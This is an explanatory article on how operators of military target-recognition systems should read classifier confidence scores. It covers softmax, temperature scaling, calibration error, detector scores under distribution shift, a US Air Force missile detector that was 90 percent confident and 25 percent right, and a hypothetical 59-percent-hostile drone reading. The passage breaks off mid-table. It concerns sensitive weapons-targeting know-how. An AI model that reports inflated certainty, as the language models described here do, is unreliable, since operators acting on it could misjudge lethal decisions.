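# Teaching weapon operators what machine-learning confidence scores do and do not mean

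## What a classifier's confidence score is

A target classifier is a trained computer model that labels the objects or people in sensor data, such as a tank or a truck in a drone's video. Armed forces want such models because their cameras, radars and thermal sensors collect more imagery than analysts can look through. The software usually attaches a confidence score to each label, written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. An operator sees something like "tank, 84%" and has to decide whether to look again, ask for a second sensor, pass the object on as a possible target or drop it.

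A confidence score is a number the model calculates. An operator can treat it as a chance only if someone has compared a large number of the model's scores with how often its labels were correct, on data like the data now on the screen, and found that the two agree. People naturally read "84%" as an 84 percent chance that the object is a tank, which is sometimes correct but often isn't, and the screen looks the same either way.

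### From an image to a percentage

A classifier might label each image as a tank, an infantry fighting vehicle or a truck. It receives the image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. Through many layers, it multiplies and adds these numbers using weights learned in training, and it ends with one raw output, called a logit, for each label. Logits can be any size, and they can be negative. If the logits for an image are 4 for tank, 2 for infantry fighting vehicle and 1 for truck, the classifier labels the image "tank" because that logit is the largest.

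A last step, the softmax function, turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the total:

score for label k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_k is the raw output for label k, and K is the number of labels. For the tank this gives e^4 / (e^4 + e^2 + e^1) = 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84. The infantry fighting vehicle gets 0.11 and the truck 0.04. A typical display shows only the highest of these values, marked as confidence. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also takes the highest softmax value as the uncalibrated confidence. The paper uses radar images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle.

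The scores depend only on the differences between the raw outputs. Values of −6, −8 and −9 would also give the tank 84 percent, although all three are low. The scores must also add up to 100 percent over the labels on the list. If the object is a combine harvester and harvesters are not on the list, the full 100 percent is still split among tank, infantry fighting vehicle and truck.

Engineers can also divide the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. They call the constant the temperature.

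| Label | Raw output | Score at temperature 0.5 | Score at temperature 1 | Score at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 98% | 84% | 63% |
| Infantry fighting vehicle | 2 | 2% | 11% | 23% |
| Truck | 1 | 0.2% | 4% | 14% |

The image, the weights, the label and the order of the three candidates are the same in every column. Only the temperature differs, so the percentage depends on the temperature as well as on the evidence in the picture. If a unit's procedure requires at least 80 percent for the next step, this object passes at the first two temperatures and fails at the third.

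Softmax scores therefore have the form of probabilities, but nothing in the formula makes them match how often the model is right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example close to the military one, in which a network that scored whether an image contained a vehicle produced values too close to 0 and 1. The remedy was to move them toward the middle.

### Calibration and how to measure it

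Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies. Of all the outputs scored 0.8, about 80 percent are right; of those scored 0.6, about 60 percent. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that set off most of the current research on the subject, write the condition as

P(label is right | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration describes groups of outputs. A single object either is a tank or isn't, so a score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is a tank and by 0.7 if it isn't. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that no score other than 0 or 1 can be exactly right about one case. An operator who sees one 70 percent identification turn out wrong has learned almost nothing about the model's calibration. Ten such identifications with seven right would fit a calibrated model,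 though ten is far too few to establish that the model is calibrated.

To check a model, testers run it on images whose true labels they know, group the outputs by similar scores, and calculate each group's average score and the share of its outputs that were right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. Points on the diagonal mean that scores and frequencies agree. Points below it mean that the model is overconfident, because its scores are higher than the share it gets right, and points above it mean that it is underconfident. The diagram does not show how many outputs are in each group, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a point that looks alarming may be based on only a few images.

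A single number can stand in for the diagram. The calibration error (in the literature, "expected calibration error" or ECE) is the average gap between score and rate of being right, with each group weighted by its size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (outputs in the group / all outputs) × |share right − average score|

Suppose a detector produces 300 detections in a test. It scores 200 of them near 0.9, but only 140 of those, or 70 percent, are right, so the gap between score and accuracy is 0.20. It scores the other 100 near 0.6, and 55 are right, a gap of 0.05. The calibration error is (200/300) × 0.20 + (100/300) × 0.05 = 0.15. The score overstates the detector's accuracy by 15 percentage points on average, and by 20 for the detections scored near 0.9.

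The formula uses the absolute value of the difference, so the calibration error measures the size of the problem but not its direction. A model that is 15 points overconfident gets the same figure as one that is 15 points underconfident, although operators would need to adjust for them in opposite ways. Comparing the average score with the overall share right shows the direction, but errors in different groups can cancel out. If 160 of the 200 high-scoring detections in the example were right, along with 80 of the 100 lower-scoring ones, the average score and the overall share right would both be 0.80. Yet the first group would be overconfident by 10 points and the second underconfident by 20, giving a calibration error of 0.13. Results also vary with the number of groups a tester chooses, so a supplier's figure alone is less useful than the diagram with the counts written on it.

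### Accuracy is a separate matter

A model can be accurate and badly calibrated, so a buyer can't judge its calibration from its accuracy alone. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, trained a network to predict rain from Australian weather records. The network was right 79.5 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.089. They then applied isotonic regression, which uses labelled data to fit a staircase-shaped curve that maps old scores to new ones. Accuracy rose only slightly, to 79.7 percent, while the calibration error fell to 0.008.

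A model can also be calibrated but useless. If half of the images in a test show tanks, a program that ignores the image and outputs "tank, 50%" every time has a calibration error of zero. Lane contrasts a similar example with a model that gives 80 percent to half of the cases and 20 percent to the rest, with outcomes that match those rates. Both models are calibrated, but only the second separates more likely cases from less likely ones. A user therefore needs assurance that a score separates tanks from other things and that its values match observed frequencies.

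Both properties depend on the data as well as the model. They can fail when the data in use differ from the test data (a distribution shift) or when real targets make up a different share of the objects examined than they did in the test (a change in the base rate).

### Why training pushes scores up, and the usual repair

During training, the model processes images with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the score the model gave to the true label. If the image above really shows a tank, the penalty is about 0.17 for a score of 0.84 and about 0.02 for a score of 0.98, even though the label is right both times. Once a model classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the remaining way to reduce the penalty is to spread the raw outputs further apart, which pushes the scores toward 100 percent. Such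 scores are justified on the training images, since the model gets almost all of them right, but on new images it makes more mistakes and the scores stay high.

Guo and colleagues described this mechanism in 2017, after comparing an image classifier of 1998 design with a much deeper network on a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. The older network had a calibration error of 4.85 percent, while the deeper one was more accurate but had a calibration error of 16.53 percent. They also followed a variant of the deep network through its training. Late in training, the share of test images it got wrong fell from 29 to 27 percent, but its penalty on those images rose because its scores matched actual frequencies less closely. Guo and colleagues found that larger models and weaker restraints on the weights went along with worse calibration, though they did not claim to have proved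 the cause. Calibration error was between 4 and 10 percent on most of the image and text collections they tried.

Later work partly supports this mechanism. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examines models that rebuild a scene from photographs and attach a confidence to each pixel. It reports that when the confidence output was trained until its penalty was as low as possible, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on others. But memorised training data cannot be the whole explanation. Lane cites a proof that certain simple classifiers are overconfident even with few adjustable weights and plenty of data, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the source of overconfidence in large networks as more complex than the classical account of overfitting suggests.

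Engineers commonly correct miscalibrated scores with temperature scaling. They set aside labelled images that the model has not trained on and find the temperature that gives the lowest penalty on them. An overconfident model gets a temperature above 1, which lowers its scores, as in the last column of the table. At very high temperatures, the top score approaches 1/K, an even split among all K labels. Temperature scaling divides every raw output for an image by the same positive number, so it cannot change the order of the labels or the model's accuracy. In tests by Guo and colleagues, this one adjustment cut the deep network's calibration error from 16.53 to 1.26 percent.

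Temperature scaling is widely used, but it depends heavily on the images set aside to fit it. These must resemble the images the model will process in use, and there must be enough of them to include some of the model's mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model gets every image right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns all scores into 100 percent. With a small set, a perfect result may be luck, and the adjustment then makes overconfidence worse. A unit that hears "we calibrated it" can reasonably ask how many images were used, where they came from, and how many the model got wrong.

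### What current image models do

The rule of thumb that neural networks are overconfident no longer holds for some recent ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories. The recent models were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 percent of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older model, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8 percent of the time with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016, but it increased EVA's error on heavily corrupted images.

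The second half of the study gives reason to doubt that a modern system's scores err on the cautious side. Hekler and colleagues also retrained several of the models on four kinds of medical image, with as few as 780 pictures in a collection and sometimes only two categories. Much of the ImageNet pattern disappeared. The more accurate models were also better calibrated, and on deliberately corrupted skin images, calibration error rose along with mistakes for both recent and older models. They attribute the difference to training, because the recent models had already seen vast numbers of pictures similar to those in ImageNet. A classifier for radar or thermal images of military vehicles is probably closer to the medical case, with scarce images, few categories and one type of sensor. That is an inference, so it is sensible to measure each system's calibration.

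### Scores on boxes

Most video and drone systems use an object detector, which has to find objects before it can label them. It draws boxes on the image, up to hundreds per frame, and gives each box a score. The score reflects both whether there is an object where the box is and whether the label is right.

Detectors differ widely in calibration even when they learn from the same images. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on the same daytime road scenes. In clear weather, the three from the YOLO family, a fast and widely used design, had calibration errors of about 0.02. Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, had an error of 0.20, and DETR, which is built on the transformer architecture, had 0.44. These figures don't show whether the scores were too high or too low. But a score of 70% can stand for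 very different rates of being right on different detectors, so experience with one system's scores does not carry over to the next.

Calibration error is measured only on the boxes that the detector drew, so a low error does not mean that the detector found most of the objects. An object that it missed has no box and no score. At night, the smallest YOLO model in the comparison found only about 9 percent of the buses, but its calibration error was 0.014, slightly better than by day. When the screen shows no boxes, the operator has no score for how likely it is that nothing is there.

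The definition of a correct box is also a choice. The usual rule divides the area shared by the drawn box and the true box by the total area they cover, and counts a result of at least 0.5 as correct. This works well enough for large objects. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in thermal images from drones, where a person may fill a box of 4 by 12 pixels. Shifting such a box two pixels sideways and one pixel up reduces the overlap to 0.30, so the detection counts as wrong even though the box is still on the person. Of the detections that failed the rule with no other person nearby, 83.8 percent passed a distance-based measure. When Zhang and Su trained a detector to match its scores to the overlap rule, calibration got worse in all three groups of images they examined, because training lowered scores that should have been high. For very small targets, a score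 of 0.8 may therefore describe the chance that the box is placed accurately, while the operator wants to know the chance that a person is there.

The software also processes boxes after the network produces them, for instance by merging duplicates. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that these steps turned Faster R-CNN's object scores from underconfident to overconfident. So testers need to check the final score shown on the screen. Miscalibrated scores can probably be corrected on familiar data. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that fitting a correction after training sharply reduced the calibration error of every detector on every dataset it covered.

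Someone still has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system flags an object. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that evaluations commonly fix it at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5, and that better-calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee a particular rate of missed objects.

### Votes, similarities and rankings

Some displays also use "confidence" for quantities calculated in other ways. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) lists several. Some simple statistical models output class probabilities directly. An ensemble, which is a model made up of many smaller ones, can report the share of its members that voted for the label. If 84 of 100 members vote "tank", the display may read 84 percent, which measures agreement among the members. Members trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, so their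 agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

The designers of an ensemble of detectors must also decide how to count members that drew no box around an object. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) counts each of them as a score of 0. If four detectors score an object at 0.9 and a fifth misses it, the average under that rule is 0.72. If the designers averaged only the four that found it, the screen would show 0.90.

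A similarity score has even less to do with frequencies. Systems that match a face or a vehicle against a reference picture turn both pictures into lists of numbers and compute how close the lists are. A score of 0.8 means the lists are close on that scale. How often pairs that score 0.8 really show the same person or vehicle depends on the system and on how many candidates it searched, and can only be found by testing. Some older classifiers, such as support vector machines, output a number that can take any value, which a developer may convert to the range from 0 to 1 for display.

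Such scores can still be good for ranking. If true matches tend to score higher than false ones, an analyst with limited time does well to start at the top of the list. But the ranking doesn't show how likely any one match is to be true, and a percent sign on the display makes it easy to read a score of 80 as 80 percent certainty.

### Confidence that a language model states

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. If asked how sure it is, such a model will give a percentage or a phrase like "high confidence". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes this answer as more generated text from a model that has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. The answer does not come from a softmax over a list of targets. Language models also have internal probabilities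 for each next word, and Mattei and Loureiro report that these are fairly well calibrated after the first phase of training. Later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning tend to make the calibration worse.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which vision-language models' stated confidence was nearly 100 percent for objects that were not in the picture.

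*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 questions about laboratory images, such as gels, microscope fields and molecular structures, that trained scientists find straightforward. The best models answered 26.5 percent correctly. In a separate run, each model rated its confidence in its own answer from 1 ("essentially guessing") to 5 ("little meaningful uncertainty"). Among answers rated 4 or 5, no model was right more than about 30 percent of the time. The ratings were still somewhat informative. For the seven models that gave enough low ratings to allow a comparison, the confident answers were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the others. Two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, rated more than 96 percent of their answers 4 or 5, so their ratings were almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The 30 percent figure does not predict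 accuracy on pictures of vehicles, because the images are different and high confidence will look misplaced on any test that most models fail. But the models did not lower their ratings on a task they were mostly failing, so the ratings would not have warned an operator.

Results for other models and tasks are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a percentage with each answer. It scored them by the average squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Picking one of the four options at random and stating 25 percent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of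 question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was one of its maker's newest models, so a recent release date is no evidence of calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the relevant material was easy to find.

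A stated chance of success can be much too high and still help to rank problems. In November 2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reported a test in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open geometry problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving, and stated that chance for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average stated chance was 61.7 percent. The model solved nine, or 10.3 percent, and the calibration error was 0.51. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are few, and mathematics is very different from target recognition. Still, someone deciding which problems to try first would have done better by starting with the ones rated 75 percent or more, even though the model solved fewer than one in four of those.

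## An Air Force missile detector that was 90 percent confident and 25 percent right

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first did well on data from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then tested on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on that data at "maybe about 25 percent". He was more worried that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

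Simpson blamed the training data, which is a reasonable explanation for the low accuracy. A network that has learned from oblique views of a missile may have no useful examples of the same missile from above. The change of sensor and angle was a distribution shift. But the training data alone doesn't explain the 90 percent confidence. A person who saw a familiar object from a strange angle would probably become less sure, but a network's score may not fall, and explaining why takes some mathematics.

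### Gaps in the public account

The account is based on an officer's remarks, and no test report is public. It omits the number of images and missiles, the program's name, the type of model, and the method used to measure the 90 percent. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so an outsider can't tell which change reduced the accuracy.

The 90 percent could be the average score. In that case the program was overconfident by 65 percentage points, and its calibration error was at least 0.65. It could also mean that 90 percent of the outputs scored above some threshold. If that threshold was 0.5, the average score was at least 0.45, which is still at least 20 points above the 25 percent accuracy. Or it could be the accuracy that the developers had measured earlier and expected to see again. The case would then be an example of a test result that failed to carry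 over, and not evidence about confidence scores. Simpson's wording fits the first two readings better.

It is also unclear what the 25 percent measures. If only a quarter of the program's detections were missiles, its high scores on them were badly wrong. But if the program found only a quarter of the missiles and was nearly always right about those, its scores could have been close to calibrated, because missed missiles got no score. Simpson's description of the program as "confidently wrong" suggests false detections or wrong labels.

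Some retellings have changed the details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* called the missile a surface-to-air missile and the 90 percent a "confidence interval", which is a statistical range around an estimate. In 2026 Air Force Times reported 25 percent accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a change of data in a test. An instructor can reasonably use the case to illustrate an effect that researchers have measured elsewhere, but its two numbers are too vague to show how large that effect is.

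### Why a strange picture can get a high score

An ordinary classifier applies the same multiplications and additions to every picture, without checking whether the picture resembles those it was trained on. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, compare this to fitting a curve through a set of points. The curve gives a value for every input. That value is close to the truth where the points are dense, but it can be far off in a wide gap between them.

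The softmax then splits 100 percent among the labels on the list, even if none of them fits. Suppose launchers in the training images typically had a raw output of 9 for "launcher". A long trailer seen from above gets 1 for "launcher", −3 for "truck" and −4 for "bridge". The 1 is low for a launcher but well above the other two outputs, so "launcher" scores 98 percent. Designers can add a "none of these" label, but it needs training examples, and no collection of images can cover everything that is not a target.

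For many networks, scores can even rise as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built with ReLU, a very common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every raw output is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. If someone multiplies all the values of an input x by a growing factor α, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the raw output for label k is

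z_k = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the weights for that label in that region and a_k is the constant. As α grows, so does the gap between the top label and the others, and the top score approaches 100 percent. The only exceptions are rare inputs that produce an exact tie and regions where two labels have identical weights. In the earlier example, a tank had a raw output of 4 against 2 and 1 for the other labels, which gave it 84 percent. Ignoring the constants, doubling the input gives 8, 4 and 2, and a score of 98 percent. Tripling it gives 99.7 percent, although the input has not become any more like a tank. A fixed temperature doesn't prevent this, because a larger α makes up for it.

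Hein and colleagues point out that the proof does not directly cover camera images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far out a picture can move. They therefore also measured scores on real and artificial images. One of their networks sorted small photographs into ten categories, so an even split would give each category a score of 0.10. They trained it once in the usual way and once with an added penalty for high scores on noise, including noise they had altered to raise the score.

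| Images | Average top score, usual training | Average top score, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar test photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Photographs from 100 other categories | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.00 | 0.11 |

None of the available labels was correct for the images below the first row. With the usual training, scores fell on unfamiliar images, but by far too little to be useful. A threshold low enough to keep 95 percent of the familiar photographs also let through 78 percent of the house numbers. Training with noise cut that to 12 percent, but the figure for photographs from other categories stayed at about 71 percent. The noise training worked on images that looked nothing like the training set but did almost nothing for ordinary photographs of other things, which are closer to what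 a military sensor would pick up. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding an extra class of a particular form rules out arbitrarily high confidence, but this guarantee also applies only to inputs far from the training data.

### Calibration as conditions get worse

In Simpson's test the correct label was presumably on the list, but the view had changed. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of shift on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They took the test images of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and distorted them in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They compared several methods of producing confidence scores, and accuracy and calibration got worse with all of them as the distortion grew.

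Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted to undistorted images, worked well under mild distortion but fell behind as the distortion grew. The table shows the median calibration error across all distorted versions and the error that the worst quarter of them reached or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
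| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On photographs, temperature scaling was still better than no correction. On online advertising records with scrambled entries, it was worse, with a median error of 0.113 compared with 0.097 for no correction. Ensembles did best on most measures, and making a single network larger did not help. Five networks were enough for most of the gain, but they need about five times the computing power of one, which may be hard to find on a drone.

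Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 other classes. Among the sequences that scored 0.9 or more, even the best method was right less than 65 percent of the time. This result from a published experiment is the closest to Simpson's story. The networks are old now, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

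### Radar, infrared and aerial images

Researchers on radar target recognition have long tested how models handle changes in viewing angle. Their usual dataset, MSTAR, contains radar images of ten types of military vehicle. In one standard test, described in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), a model learns from images taken at a depression angle (how far below the horizontal the radar looks) of 17 degrees, then labels images taken at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. The angle matters partly because vehicles cast shadows in radar images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) notes that a steeper view shortens the shadows, which may change how a target looks to the model.

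Most such tests report only accuracy. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* also measured calibration, for three networks trained on MSTAR images at 15 degrees and tested on images at 17 and 30 degrees. The simplest network was right 97.9 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.011. ResNet-18, a widely used deeper network, had a calibration error of 0.034. The third, a variant of AConvNet, was right only 76.4 percent of the time and was heavily overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.183.

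The third network had been right on 93.3 percent of the same test images one training pass earlier. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on the images its developers had, so they could not have seen the drop until someone labelled images from the new angles.

Temperature scaling helped little. The simplest network had correctly labelled every image in the set used for fitting, and the procedure chose a temperature of 0.03, which multiplies the raw outputs by about 32. Its calibration error doubled to 0.021. The error fell only from 0.183 to 0.169 for AConvNet and hardly moved for ResNet-18. The paper's own method, which also uses values from the network's inner layers, cut AConvNet's error by more than half, to 0.085, but that still leaves a gap of more than eight points. The paper describes the shift in this collection as relatively modest, whereas Simpson's test also changed the sensor.

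Recent work on detectors for aircraft and drone cameras is mostly about accuracy. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) list differences that make vehicle detectors worse in a new area, including road layout, vehicle types, resolution, lighting and angle. They used a generative model to produce labelled training images resembling the new area, and raised a standard detection measure by 4 to 23 percent over training on the original area alone. Defense One mentions artificial images as a way around the shortage of missile pictures, and these results suggest that it can work, though they do not show whether the detector's scores also become better calibrated.

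Infrared cameras avoid some lighting problems but do not generally protect against shift. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences in time of day, altitude, viewpoint, sensor and weather between collections of infrared drone images, and even within single collections. An operator who is told that a developer tested a system "on infrared drone video" therefore still does not know most of the relevant test conditions.

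In *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), several models that label each pixel of a satellite image also tended to be overconfident where clouds covered the ground. The paper's own model, which combines optical and radar images, stayed close to calibrated, so models can avoid this overconfidence when a second sensor can see through the cloud.

### Objects that resemble a target

An unknown object that resembles a known type is harder to catch than noise or house numbers. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested this with photographs of 100 aircraft variants. They put 50 of the variants on the classifier's list of known types and used the other 50 as unknowns. Among the unknown aircraft that the classifier scored at 0.9 or higher, they counted how many each method accepted as a known type.

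| Method | Known aircraft rejected | High-scoring unknown aircraft accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the softmax score | 47.5% | 86.9% |
| ViM, which measures how far an image's features lie from the main patterns in the training data | 83.7% | 2.9% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 69.8% | 7.1% |

Their method checks whether the new image is close enough to the training examples of the type the classifier proposes. When all the methods rejected the same share of known aircraft, it accepted fewer of the high-scoring unknowns than the others did. But at the setting in the table, it rejected seven in ten known aircraft. An operator who has to identify aircraft quickly would probably find that hard to accept.

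A better network did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues replaced an older image model with a newer one, the softmax method correctly identified 49.5 percent of known aircraft, up from 10.1 percent, but it also accepted 86.9 percent of high-scoring unknowns, up from 48.4 percent. An overall acceptance rate can hide this weakness. On bird photographs, a threshold accepted 16.3 percent of all unknown species, but 44.2 percent of those that scored at least 0.9. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, likewise trace unjustified high confidence to unknown objects whose features overlap with those of known classes.

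Another difficulty with detectors is that a low score may mean either an unknown object or no object at all. *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection* (Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos, 2025) found that methods that apply a threshold to a single score often confuse the two when one aircraft has to detect others in flight. The paper's method combines several scores to sort detections into known objects, unknown objects and background. For an operator, "unknown object" is more useful than a low percentage because it gives a reason to look again.

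### Repairing scores in new conditions

A fixed correction, such as taking 20 points off every score in bad weather, would not be safe. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, reports that scores in new conditions may be too high or too low, and that the error can differ by class, object size and region. Standard recalibration needs labelled local images, and a newly arrived unit is unlikely to have many.

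Some methods try to recalibrate without new labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that existing ones overestimate accuracy in the new conditions, and proposes a more realistic estimate. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested detectors that locate objects in three dimensions around a vehicle. On corrupted data, ordinary recalibration left the scores about as badly calibrated as no recalibration. Corrections that also accounted for how densely the training data covered similar cases did consistently better. Some methods therefore beat plain temperature scaling, but an operator can't apply them at the screen because they have to be built into the system.

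A detector can still have other faults after its confidence scores are corrected. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a fog experiment in which recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still became worse at locating objects. In another study it covers, a detector in unfamiliar conditions failed mostly by missing objects. Developers had set its thresholds on familiar data, which does not guarantee how many objects it will miss elsewhere.

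### What an operator can notice

An operator often has information that the score leaves out, such as which sensor is supplying the images, how steeply it points down, and whether snow or leaves cover the ground. In Simpson's test, the move from an oblique to an overhead view would have been obvious to anyone looking at the pictures. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Cropsey argues that in narrow uses people still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, and can check the software's output. That is plausible for a clear picture of a tank, but less so for a radar image or a person who fills a few dozen pixels.

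An operator who sees a change knows that earlier test results may no longer apply, but not how much the change matters. The three radar networks processed the same images from the same angles, and their calibration errors were about 1, 3 and 18 points. Nobody could have identified the network with the 18-point error by looking at the images. An operator who notices a new angle can ask whether anyone has tested this model at that angle, and treat the score as uncalibrated if nobody has.

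Camouflage mostly leads to missed targets, which have no score. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but it fits the finding that detectors in new conditions fail mainly by missing things. A good decoy, by contrast, is likely to get a high score because, like the unknown aircraft, it is not on the detector's list but closely resembles something that is. The operator has to look for other signs, such as a lack of tracks or heat in the wrong places.

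A system may correctly label a burnt-out tank "tank" with a high score, but the score does not measure whether the tank can still fight. Damage and movable parts can also change a vehicle's outline. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists changes of shape and pose, partial cover and jamming among the conditions that a radar recogniser should withstand. These are design goals, and an operator can't assume that a particular system meets them.

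Some changes may not be visible on the screen, such as a software update or a new video compression setting. A single score is unlikely to reveal them, but the average over several hundred detections might, since in experiments by Hein and colleagues the average score fell from 0.95 on familiar photographs to 0.80 on house numbers. A supervisor or a monitoring program could watch for such a drop. But if the 90 percent in Simpson's test was an average score, it may have looked normal, and only checking some detections against the truth would have exposed the problem.

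## What a score of 59 percent hostile does and does not say

The program in Simpson's test looked for missiles, and testers can usually find out whether an object was a missile. A score for whether people are hostile is harder to check. In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, the military pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson describe a future soldier who sends a pocket-sized drone down a trail. Fifteen minutes later, the soldier's tablet reports three adult men one kilometre ahead and approaching. The application gives them a 59 percent chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. It offers three options: investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a strike.

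Eichler and Thompson expect some soldiers to treat 59 percent as a coin toss and others to treat it as nearly certain. They compare this to the 2016 US presidential election. Forecasts gave Donald Trump about a 30 percent chance of winning, many people took that to mean he had no chance, and critics blamed the models when he won. Soldiers who make the same mistake will either let the software decide for them or stop using it once it seems to have been wrong. Eichler and Thompson therefore want the military to teach operators basic statistics and the psychology of bias. They would also give units "application translators", officers or sergeants who know the software well enough to explain and debug it.

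They are right that one surprise doesn't discredit a model, but operators can use the same reasoning to excuse a bad one.

### Fifty-nine out of which hundred?

Eichler and Thompson explain the score as a frequency: 59 times out of 100, the group "will be deemed hostile". This is correct only if the score is calibrated for cases like this one. The soldier will meet these three men once, and they either are hostile or aren't. The 100 cases are other groups that received about the same score, and their record helps the soldier only as far as this group resembles them. A single score for the group also can't show that one man is hostile and the other two aren't.

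Suppose testers collect 1,000 groups that the software scored at 59 percent and find that 590 were hostile. The score is then calibrated over the whole test, but the results might divide like this:

| Where the drone saw the group | Groups scored 59% | Hostile | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trails near the front line, at night | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Paths near villages, by day | 600 | 250 | 42% |
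| All groups | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |

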